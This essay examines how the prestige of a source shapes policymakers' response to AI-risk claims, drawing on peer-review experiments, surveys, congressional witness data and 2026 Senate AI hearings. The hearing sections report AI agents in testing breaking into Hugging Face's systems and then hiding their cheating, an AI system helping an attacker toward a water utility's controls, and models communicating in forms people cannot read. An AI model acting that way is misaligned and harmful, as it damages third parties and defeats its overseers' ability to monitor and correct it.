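Because some reviewers saw no name, Huber and colleagues could tell that Smith's fame helped the paper and that Inoua's obscurity hurt it. Doberstein's swaps couldn't separate the two effects, since replacing one name with another measures only the difference between them. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought that the data supported the paper's conclusions better, though the data were the same. Reviewers whose own work was widely cited responded to the names much as other reviewers did.

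Fame also made people more willing to read the paper, as Merton's Matthew effect predicts. Of the researchers who answered an invitation naming Smith, 38.5% accepted, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The gap between Inoua and no name could easily be due to chance.

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, varied the university named on an abstract and found almost no effect on how scientists rated it. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate one abstract each. The abstract appeared to come from a leading American university such as Harvard or MIT, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university abroad. The scientists scored its originality, credibility, significance and clarity, which together gave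 a score from 4 to 20. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that any average effect of the university or country was smaller than about 0.3 points. Across 36 comparisons they found two statistically significant differences, roughly what chance would produce. In one of them, contrary to the expected bias, political scientists were less willing to pick the abstract for a conference when it appeared to come from a top university.

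The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a person's name carries more information than a university's. Reviewers associate Smith's name with decades of work they may have read, but when they see "Harvard" beside an unfamiliar name, they learn only that the university hired that person.

The tasks were also different. Huber and colleagues' reviewers had to decide whether a journal should publish a full paper, which contains many doubtful passages that a reader can interpret generously or harshly. Nielsen and colleagues' participants read one abstract in an online survey, and nothing depended on their answers. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the effects might be larger where reviewers have more at stake. Only about 7% of the scientists they contacted finished the survey, and those most impressed by status may have been the least inclined to take part. Huber and colleagues, however,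 tested only one paper, and anonymous reviewers were almost evenly split on it. A name is most likely to change a decision in such a case, and the effect might have been much smaller for an obviously excellent or terrible paper.

Nielsen and colleagues review earlier experiments with universities' names, which had mixed results. When the *American Economic Review* randomly hid authors' names from some reviewers, this didn't change how papers from high-ranked universities fared against papers from low-ranked ones. A prestigious computer science conference, however, assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see who the authors were and two who couldn't. Those who could see were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities. This exception matters here because computer science produces most technical claims about AI.

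The apparent conflict between Nielsen and colleagues' result and Doberstein's may arise because readers care a lot about what kind of institution a text comes from and very little about its rank among institutions of that kind. The University of Toronto's name made a great difference to Doberstein's Canadian analysts, who were comparing a university with think tanks known for their politics, whereas Nielsen's scientists were comparing one university with another. If this explanation is right, policymakers would take a warning about AI much more seriously from any respectable university than from a campaign group, and Oxford's name would add little more. This is a guess, because an official with no training in the subject may rely more on a university's fame than a scientist would.

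### What anonymous review can and cannot fix

Huber and colleagues conclude that journals should at least hide authors and reviewers from one another. Policymakers could sometimes do something similar. For example, a committee's staff could shortlist written evidence with the names removed, and an agency could remove names from proposals when it decides which AI risk research to fund. This would deal with the bias that Huber and colleagues measured, which arises when someone judges a text they already have.

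Unknown authors might gain less from anonymous review than they hope. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua as the author judged the paper more kindly than those who accepted an invitation without a name. When Huber and colleagues accounted for this, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained large. On this evidence, anonymity mainly removes the advantage of famous authors.

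Other evidence for anonymity is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that those where reviewers could see authors' names had fewer papers by people new to the conference. But conferences that hide names may differ from the rest in other ways. In the best-known test, in the early 1980s, Peters and Ceci took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, gave them invented authors and institutions, and resubmitted them to the same journals. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that the journals recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine. The study has been widely criticised. If reviewers are inconsistent, many of those papers might have failed the second time even under their original names.

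Much of what reaches policymakers can't be anonymous. Officials can see who is testifying at a hearing, and they can find out who wrote most reports by searching for a sentence from the text. Anonymity also doesn't help people whose warnings never reach policymakers.

Hiding authors' names also removes information that officials need. If a report describes dangerous behaviour in an unreleased AI model, the reader should know whether the author works for the company that built it. Knowing the employer helps the reader understand how the author could have seen the behaviour and what the author might gain or lose by describing it. Officials also couldn't consider the author's past record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence of expertise. A committee could get some of the benefits of both anonymous and named review by scoring each submission without names, then revealing the authors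 and asking its staff to explain any change in the score.

### What policymakers notice besides the author

Anonymous review only helps if readers can tell good research from bad. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, give some reason to doubt that policymakers can. In November 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,713 people in American city and county governments. Participants in this kind of experiment choose between pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much each feature affects the choice. Each participant compared four pairs of programmes meant to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Tables listed 15 features of each programme and its evaluation, but didn't say who did the research.

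Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, but how the effect was measured made little difference to them. A randomised experiment raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.2 points over a focus group, a difference indistinguishable from zero, even though a focus group gathers experiences and opinions and can hardly establish that a programme reduced evictions. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points, while favourable political conditions added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones.

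Participants also trusted an evaluation more if it reported a large effect, with everything else equal. Similarly, Huber and colleagues' reviewers found the same data more convincing under Smith's name. If officials judge warnings as these participants judged evaluations, they might think a prediction of enormous harm from AI is better supported just because the harm is enormous. That would favour the threat models with the highest death tolls, whoever presented them. However, a housing programme that works is good news, and people may well react differently to a warning.

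Spohn and colleagues didn't vary the source, so their experiment doesn't show how much a name would have mattered. Policymakers who ignore methods may have little else to judge a claim by and so rely heavily on who wrote it, or they may care so much about results that they hardly notice the author.

The sample is also a problem. Spohn and colleagues emailed about 228,000 local government employees, and 0.7% replied. Of those, nearly 72% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 2.5% held elected office. But people who volunteer for a survey about research probably like research more than their colleagues do, so those who didn't reply seem unlikely to be more careful about methods.

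### Whether trust in a source changes opinions

Doberstein measured credibility ratings, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind about the minimum wage, because an analyst can rate a report credible and still believe the opposite.

In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) measured trust and opinions in about 2,500 Americans in the autumn of 2020. They invented a news outlet called 24hr Nation so that participants would have no existing feelings about it. Some participants read that it had won an award for independent journalism and, about a week later, that it met every standard of a media watchdog. Others read that it had won a mock award for bad journalism and broke basic standards. A control group saw only its name and logo. The bad reputation lowered trust in the outlet by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and roughly half of the effect on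 trust remained after an average of six days.

Participants then read opinion articles credited to 24hr Nation. One argued for short-time work, a policy in which the state tops up the wages of employees whose hours have been cut. The outlet's reputation had no detectable effect on how persuasive this article was, but it did affect how persuasive readers found an article for protecting American industry from foreign competition. Readers who had heard good things about the outlet moved 0.38 points towards that article's view on a five-point scale, while readers who knew nothing about the outlet moved 0.18 points away. An article for gun rights showed a similar pattern, though the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

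This is nearly the reverse of what Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess expected. Following Chaiken, they thought that people would rely on the source most when a subject had little to do with them personally, and few Americans had any opinion about short-time work. Many officials are in a similar position on AI risk, so the result is a reason to doubt that a trusted name will win them over, but a weak one, because the experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect. The protectionist article also seemed to do better under the bad reputation than under none, which suggests some noise in the data.

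A smaller finding supports Medina's view that hearers compare speakers. Participants who learned to trust 24hr Nation thought slightly less of *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*, although they had read nothing new about those papers. If officials judge sources the same way, raising the standing of one AI lab or institute would slightly lower that of the others.

The place where someone speaks might also lend them authority. Witnesses before Congress often take an oath and face hostile questions, so listeners have some reason to believe them more than a press release. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) tested this repeatedly. In one experiment, 514 Americans heard a claim about Social Security, malpractice lawsuits, imported medicines or the war in Iraq, which came either from a press release or from testimony to Congress. Testimony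 did not clearly change what people thought on any of the four issues. Nyhan also tried court testimony, expert witnesses and a picture of the speaker taking an oath, and these rarely made a difference either.

These participants were ordinary citizens hearing about testimony secondhand, which is very different from being a senator who questions the head of an AI company for two hours. But the result suggests that the words "testified before Congress" add little to a warning once it reaches the public.

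### Experiments with messages about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports the full results of an experiment in late 2021, in which Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. Each type of email presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics, which made six versions in all.

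Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked a link to read more, or signed up for or attended a webinar about AI. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. These increases are relative, so if ten offices in a hundred would have responded to the background email, about thirteen would have responded to the stories or the expert information. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition.

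All the emails came from the same think tank, so the experiment didn't measure credibility transfer. Still, the offices in the comparison group, which learned about the organisation and little else, engaged the least. Apparently they were less interested in an organisation's description of itself than other offices were in something to read about AI. However, clicks only measure attention, and an office can click on an email without believing it. In 2021 few state legislators had dealt with AI, and the emails worked better in states with less experience of it, so a repeat today might find smaller effects.

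Because stories succeed with policymakers, they could draw more attention to AI risks that already have victims. Campaigners against discrimination can name a man whom the police wrongly arrested. People who warn of a permanent loss of control have no such case, so they must rely more on argument and on the standing of whoever makes it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a survey of 2,142 Americans that varied the source of a claim about AI. Participants read a short text saying either that AI could reduce energy use in buildings or that its own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. The text attributed the claim to either a scientist's research or a news article. A control group read no text. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

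The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited a scientific study and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. So the source hardly affected the rating, though the content changed it a great deal. The source made a significant difference to only one of the opinions and preferences that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the appeal of a fridge with AI. With so many outcomes, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

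This is the best evidence against the idea that prestige decides how people respond to claims about AI, but it was a weak test. The texts differed by only a few words, and the scientist was anonymous, with no mention of a Nobel Prize or a university. The news version gave the same precise figures, so readers could reasonably have assumed that those also came from scientists. The texts were about AI's electricity use, which people can measure, and readers may rely more on the source when the danger is one that nobody has yet seen. The participants were also members of the public who were paid 75 cents each and had no policy decision to make.

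### How to test an AI warning on policymakers

Schiff and Schiff studied policymakers but sent every message from the same sender. Brodeur and colleagues did vary the messenger, though they surveyed the public rather than policymakers. A direct test would show policymakers the same AI risk claim under different names.

The researchers could write one-page warnings about several of the disputed dangers, such as biological misuse, loss of control and discrimination. Each policymaker would read a few of them, each with a randomly chosen name on it. The names would need to include a famous university, a little-known one, a frontier lab, a think tank and a campaign group, and some copies should carry no name. To separate the effect of personal fame from that of affiliation, the researchers could name a well-known person on some copies and an unknown person from the same institution on others.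 By using several warnings, they could test whether a lab's name helps a claim about biological misuse more than a claim about discrimination. That comparison matters most for learning whether prestige changes the order of dangers on the agenda.

Participants should say how likely they think the claim is before and after they read the text. Dividing the odds afterwards by the odds before gives the likelihood ratio they used, and comparing this ratio across names shows how much each name changed the weight they gave the text. The researchers should also ask whether participants would meet with the author or recommend a hearing, because someone can think a danger is improbable and still think it deserves their time.

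The researchers could test for distortion by planting a serious mistake in half of the copies, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. A careful reader should rate the flawed version lower whoever wrote it. If policymakers catch the mistake under an unknown name but miss it under Oxford's, they are relying on the name instead of checking the argument. The researchers wouldn't need to know how reliable Oxford is, because they would know which copies contained the mistake.

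Finding enough policymakers would be difficult. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* drew on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. If researchers split that many people into two groups and showed each person one text, they would have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were very large, such as a rise from 50% to 73% in the share who would recommend a hearing. With 701 participants, as in Doberstein's Canadian work, they would have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 61%. Civil servants and legislators' aides are easier to recruit than legislators, and they do much of the reading.

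Experiments on sitting legislators are possible. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator, to see whether the information changed their positions. A similar project on AI could randomise which expert the briefer names.

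Putting Oxford's name on a text that nobody at Oxford wrote would deceive policymakers, and many would be angry to find out. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using a paper that Smith and Inoua had written together and showing only one of the two names. Researchers could do the same with a warning written jointly by, say, a well-known professor, a lab employee and someone from a small charity. Every version would name a real author, and the researchers could tell participants afterwards who the others were.

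## Records of who testifies to legislatures about AI

Legislatures usually publish each witness's name, along with an employer or title. Unlike survey experiments, these lists record policymakers' actual choices about whom to hear. But committees don't choose witnesses at random, so a list alone can't show whether they invited someone for prestige, expertise, or agreement with the chair.

### How a US committee chooses

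In the US Congress, a committee's members and staff suggest witnesses, and the chair has the final say. Since 1970, the rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing (Ban, Park and You 2022, *How Are Politicians Informed?*). A committee may want a range of opinions, or several witnesses who share the same one.

Staff, including fellows paid by outside organisations, do much of the searching for witnesses. They can't easily find out exactly what a possible witness believes or knows, but they can see at once where the person works. So affiliation probably matters a good deal before anyone testifies.

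The public can also learn from an invitation what the chair wants said. In September 2025 a House Judiciary panel held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" on whether the country should have one set of AI rules or follow California's. The witnesses listed in House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* were a "Distinguished Fellow", two other fellows and a distinguished professor of law. Many people have titles this impressive, and a chair who had settled on that name for the hearing probably considered their views when choosing among them.

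### Whom Congress usually hears

Ban and colleagues collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations supplied 8.9% of witnesses, think tanks and universities together 8.5%, and labour unions 2.3%. The figures combine think tanks and universities, so they can't show whether Congress prefers Harvard to a little-known college. About a fifth as many witnesses testify now as in the late 1970s, while the share from research organisations has slowly risen.

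The mix of witnesses depends on whether the committee has a bill to consider. House committees exploring a subject without a bill invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies, while those with a specific bill turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues think committees first want analysis and later want to know who will support or oppose them. If committees treat AI the same way, a union worried about job loss will tend to testify after someone has drafted a bill, and that bill may address a different danger.

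Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party didn't control the House, committees called fewer federal officials, and the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rose by two percentage points, from an average of about nine percent. Scholars' reputations don't improve when party control changes, so some of the demand for professors comes from committee chairs who want to avoid the president's staff.

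Committees do seem to benefit from researchers' testimony. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony and found that officials and researchers used the highest proportion of them, while ordinary citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923 words. However, this count measures how witnesses talk, not whether they are right. A professor could score well and still be wrong, and someone who lost welfare payments to a faulty algorithm would score badly even if their account were true.

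The best evidence on what happens when Congress can't judge experts for itself comes from the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress set up the office in 1972 to advise it on new technology, and a new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied on it most then drew a smaller share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities, a drop of at least 24%. The office's staff had helped committees find scientists and sort through competing opinions, and both apparently became harder without them. However, the comparison relies on only two heavily affected committees, and House leaders cut committee staff at the same time.

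A committee in that position would probably call the scientists its staff had already heard of. If so, weakening Congress's own expertise makes a scientist's fame matter more in who gets called. Ban and colleagues didn't measure fame, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

The sociologist Thomas Maher and colleagues found in a 2020 study that social scientists testified to Congress 15,506 times from 1946 to 2016, increasingly on behalf of think tanks. Economists testified far more often than sociologists, psychologists, political scientists or anthropologists. On that record, an economist with a warning about AI and jobs can get a hearing more easily than an anthropologist with a warning about surveillance.

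### Six Senate hearings on AI

The closest study of AI testimony is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then read the testimony in passages of one to six lines and grouped the passages by theme.

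Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leach labels eight of them purely as technology industry. Thirteen have some industry label, past or present, but they include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University well known for criticising AI companies. It would be odd to count either as an industry representative.

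Sorting the 21 by their main post makes it possible to set them beside the long-run figures from Ban and colleagues.

| Type of witness | All congressional hearings, 1960–2018 | Six Senate AI hearings, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9% | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Trade associations | 6% | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 of 21 (5%) |
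| Federal officials | 25% | none |
| Labour unions | 2% | none |
| Everyone else | 38% | 2 of 21 (10%) |

Companies and researchers both had four or five times their usual share. This doesn't prove that senators favoured them unfairly, since any committee studying an industry calls people from that industry, and 21 witnesses is a small number. It is more revealing that no witness came from a union, although job loss was already one of the main public fears about AI, and that none came from the federal agencies that would have to enforce any new rules.

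The nine company witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. But three were lesser-known heads of small firms such as Reality Defender, and they testified at the hearing on election deepfakes, where their knowledge was obviously relevant. Of the seven academics, two were from Berkeley and the others were from Montreal, New York University, Boston University, the City University of New York and Georgetown, a list that isn't limited to the world's most prestigious universities. Bengio and Berkeley's Stuart Russell are among the best-known people in their field, so personal fame may have counted for more than the university's name, as it seemed to in the experiments on peer reviewers.

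Leach's main finding is that senators repeated the industry's claims about AI and dropped the qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the next hearing, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senator Dick Durbin, whom Leach also quotes, kept much of the original caution, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what companies "could" do.

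In some of Leach's other examples, the senator spoke before the company witness did. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third. Similarly, Senator Chris Coons worried about China's values shaping AI at the first hearing, well before the head of a deepfake company warned against the "Chinese model" at the fifth. The transcripts don't show whether the senators had picked up these ideas earlier from companies, in private or through the news, or had believed them all along.

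Academics contributed to the optimism too. Russell estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the hearing where they both testified, Blumenthal, the chair, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of the most eminent scientists in AI had his attention, but he didn't treat their proposal as realistic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that senators simply defer to prestige.

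Leach is a critic of the industry who believes AI models only copy patterns and will never live up to the companies' promises. A reader who disagrees will find fewer misunderstandings in the transcripts than Leach does. The study has no comparison group, such as hearings without company witnesses or the same senators' earlier speeches, and Leach gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up. The study shows that senators and executives often talked alike, but it can't show that the executives' standing was the reason.

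American witness lists also omit everyone the committee passed over. British committees' choices are easier to study because the committees take written evidence from anyone and publish most of it. The House of Lords committee on AI that reported in 2018 received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses. A researcher could have specialists grade the submissions with the names removed, then check whether the committee was more likely to question people from famous institutions than others whose written evidence was equally good.

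### Meetings behind closed doors

Much of the Senate's early education on AI happened in private. In late 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 guests. The first had 22 guests, about half of whom ran or had run technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman. The day before that forum, Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I.*, criticised the government for limiting who took part in the discussion.

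The complaint was fair in that the public couldn't watch, but less fair about the guest list. The first forum included three union leaders, a much larger share than unions get at ordinary hearings, along with civil rights leaders and researchers who study discrimination by AI systems. At a later forum on "doomsday scenarios", Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave senators opposite advice. The Senate published the guests' written statements but no transcripts, so outsiders can tell who attended but not whom the senators listened to.

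Three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a different set of experts in private and public meetings. In April 2026, he held a livestreamed panel at the Capitol on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and researchers from Montreal and Beijing. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, so many of them had probably come because they were already worried.

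Sanders then invited his fellow senators to a private briefing on 16 September. They had a real incident to discuss, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders promised senators "some of the leading experts in the world": Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

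The senators had different reasons to listen to each of the three speakers. Hinton had a Nobel Prize, and Tegmark had a post at MIT and years of campaigning. Cotra was much less famous but had studied the incident itself. Afterwards Tegmark said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, as Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. But Tegmark was not neutral about the effect of his own briefing, and senators who had just learned about the break-in might have been alarmed even if no one eminent had spoken to them.

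### The rogue AI hearing of September 2026

Two weeks after the briefing, Senator Josh Hawley chaired a public hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) names five witnesses. Three led small organisations that study the risks of advanced AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm.

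Few members of the public would recognise those three organisations, so general prestige is a poor explanation for their presence. Knowledge is a better one, at least for METR, which had investigated the break-in. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter was able to tell the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and around 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents had then spent days trying to hide their cheating. An official who wanted to understand the incident would have had good reason to choose Painter over a more prestigious witness, such as a Nobel laureate.

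The testimony was less independent than a list of separate organisations suggests, because much of the detail at both events came from one short METR investigation. Painter presented the investigation, Cotra had spoken to senators about it, and Kokotajlo also drew on it, complaining that OpenAI had given METR only six days on its premises.

Gaudette, the only witness who worked for a private company, gave a more modest warning about human criminals and neglected passwords. He said that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. He described an AI system that had guided an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

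The mix of witnesses depends heavily on who convenes the hearing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*, the witnesses at a House hearing on AI security in June included a Google vice president, the head of a security start-up and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded. In their statement for that hearing, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked to hear soon from federal cybersecurity officials. A week later Sarah Myers West, a critic of the industry, testified to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing whose title included "American Dominance". AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) describes her evidence on the industry's risks to the economy. The committee's minority may well have chosen her as a witness.

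Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it was invited only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. In July, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had been due to meet the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). The head of a frontier lab can decline a hearing and still see senators privately, whereas a hearing may be a small nonprofit's best chance to address them. A count of witnesses in September 2026 would therefore miss OpenAI's influence.

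### Former lab employment as a credential

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo first told the senators that part of his work at OpenAI had been to forecast the future of AI. He then explained why he had resigned, and only then mentioned the small nonprofit he now leads. This is the natural order for the story, but it also put his strongest credential first.

Committees value that credential. The last hearing Leach studied, "Insiders' Perspectives", had four witnesses, including William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google. Before the September briefing, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, introduced Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner who had quit Google. Current employment at an AI company also carries weight. Hawley's letter to Altman about the Hugging Face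 incident, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

People who have left an AI lab are worth listening to because they have seen things that outsiders can't and no longer need to please their employer. Some were also willing to give up money to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. Someone less convinced of the danger would probably have signed.

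Inside knowledge goes out of date, though. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before he testified, and AI research had changed a great deal since then. To show what was happening inside the company, he quoted Dan Selsam, who still worked there and had written that he barely looked at raw code any more. An official should give considerable weight to Selsam's account of his own working day, but a job at a lab lends much less authority to an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

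Departing employees are also an unusual sample of the people with the same inside knowledge. Among thousands of staff at the leading labs, a few would probably resign in alarm whether or not the alarm was justified, and those who leave for a better salary don't usually ask to testify to the Senate. The fact that some former employee is frightened is therefore only weak evidence that the alarm is justified, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The share of that person's former colleagues who agree would be much more informative, as would a specific claim that investigators can check. Kokotajlo made such a claim when he said that there had been several "rogue swarms" and that METR had been able to examine only one.

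The "insider" credential may also favour some threat models over others. People who worked at a frontier lab are well placed to notice deceptive models and careless security, so they mostly warn about those, though Mitchell is an exception. People who learned about a biased hiring system by being subjected to it have no equally prestigious credential.

### Whether testimony changes minds

Hawley announced his bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design the day before the hearing, so the witnesses can't have persuaded him to propose it, though they gave him material to argue for it. Blumenthal used the hearing to promote another bill he had already co-sponsored. Hawley's hearing also complicates the view of Ban and colleagues that committees call experts while they are still making up their minds, because he called mostly experts after he had made up his mind.

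Other senators drew different conclusions from the same testimony. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate freely when it restricts the internet so severely. Most of the Republicans stayed close to the president's position on competing with China, which they had held before Painter or Hobbhahn spoke.

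Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened. The question shows interest, and perhaps a senator learning something, but researchers would need a record of Gallego's views before and after to know whether the answer changed them. They might be able to roughly test the effect of the Sanders briefing by comparing the later votes and speeches of senators who attended with those of senators who stayed away, but those who attended were probably more worried to begin with.

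Researchers could also trace particular recommendations from testimony into later bills. Ohm asked for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hobbhahn wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that their models produce. Both ideas are specific enough to recognise in a bill, but the senator who wrote it might have got the idea from an aide, another expert or one of OpenAI's dozens of meetings.

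## The membership of official AI advisory bodies

Members of an official advisory body may have years to make a case, while a committee witness usually has an afternoon. Members also write the document that ministers and diplomats later quote. Governments and the UN publish many members' names and posts, so anyone can count how many come from each kind of institution. As with witnesses, though, a list can't show why officials chose the members.

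### Who appoints the members and who has to answer them

The two main international bodies are new. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel first met on 3 March 2026. The table compares them with two American bodies and a European one.

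| Body | Who chooses the members | Who sits | What they may say | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Yearly assessments and shorter briefs on non-military AI, without prescribing policy | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers | 34 writers, plus nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | A summary of the evidence, without recommendations | Nobody |
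| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | The federal standards agency admits organisations that apply | More than 280 organisations | Technical advice on guidelines and standards | Nobody |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | The commerce secretary | People from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories | Findings and recommendations for the president | Nobody |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | The European Commission | Experts who can show independence from AI companies | Advice, and formal alerts about dangerous models | The Commission may investigate after an alert, but need not |

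The EU panel comes closest to having power, because its alerts can start an investigation. The others depend almost entirely on officials' respect, which gives whoever appoints them a reason to want famous names. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to chair the Safety Report. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel's members later elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

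The UN panel and the Safety Report are not allowed to recommend policies, but they still decide which dangers to describe and at what length. According to Haas's account of epistemic communities, experts have the most influence when they define the problem.

### Invited researchers without influence

A seat on an advisory body may bring very little influence. The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office for testing advanced models, and its consortium brought companies together with universities and civil society groups. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) used the consortium as one of two case studies of how researchers on AI's social effects try to reach policymakers. Oduro and colleagues conclude that "translating" findings into simpler language, as these researchers are often urged to do, isn't enough, because influence also depends on building relationships,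 and academics don't meet officials on equal terms. Similarly, according to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, industry's dominance had a chilling effect on the consortium.

Three of the study's four researchers work at Data & Society, which specialises in AI's social effects, so they have some interest in the conclusion. But what happened to the U.S. AI Safety Institute fits their account. In September 2024 it held a listening session with academics and civil society leaders, who wanted tests of AI models to include social as well as technical perspectives, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The National AI Advisory Committee gave the institute similar advice. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a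 Sociotechnical Approach* quotes the committee's warning that a "narrow view of AI safety" would give an incomplete picture of whether systems were safe.

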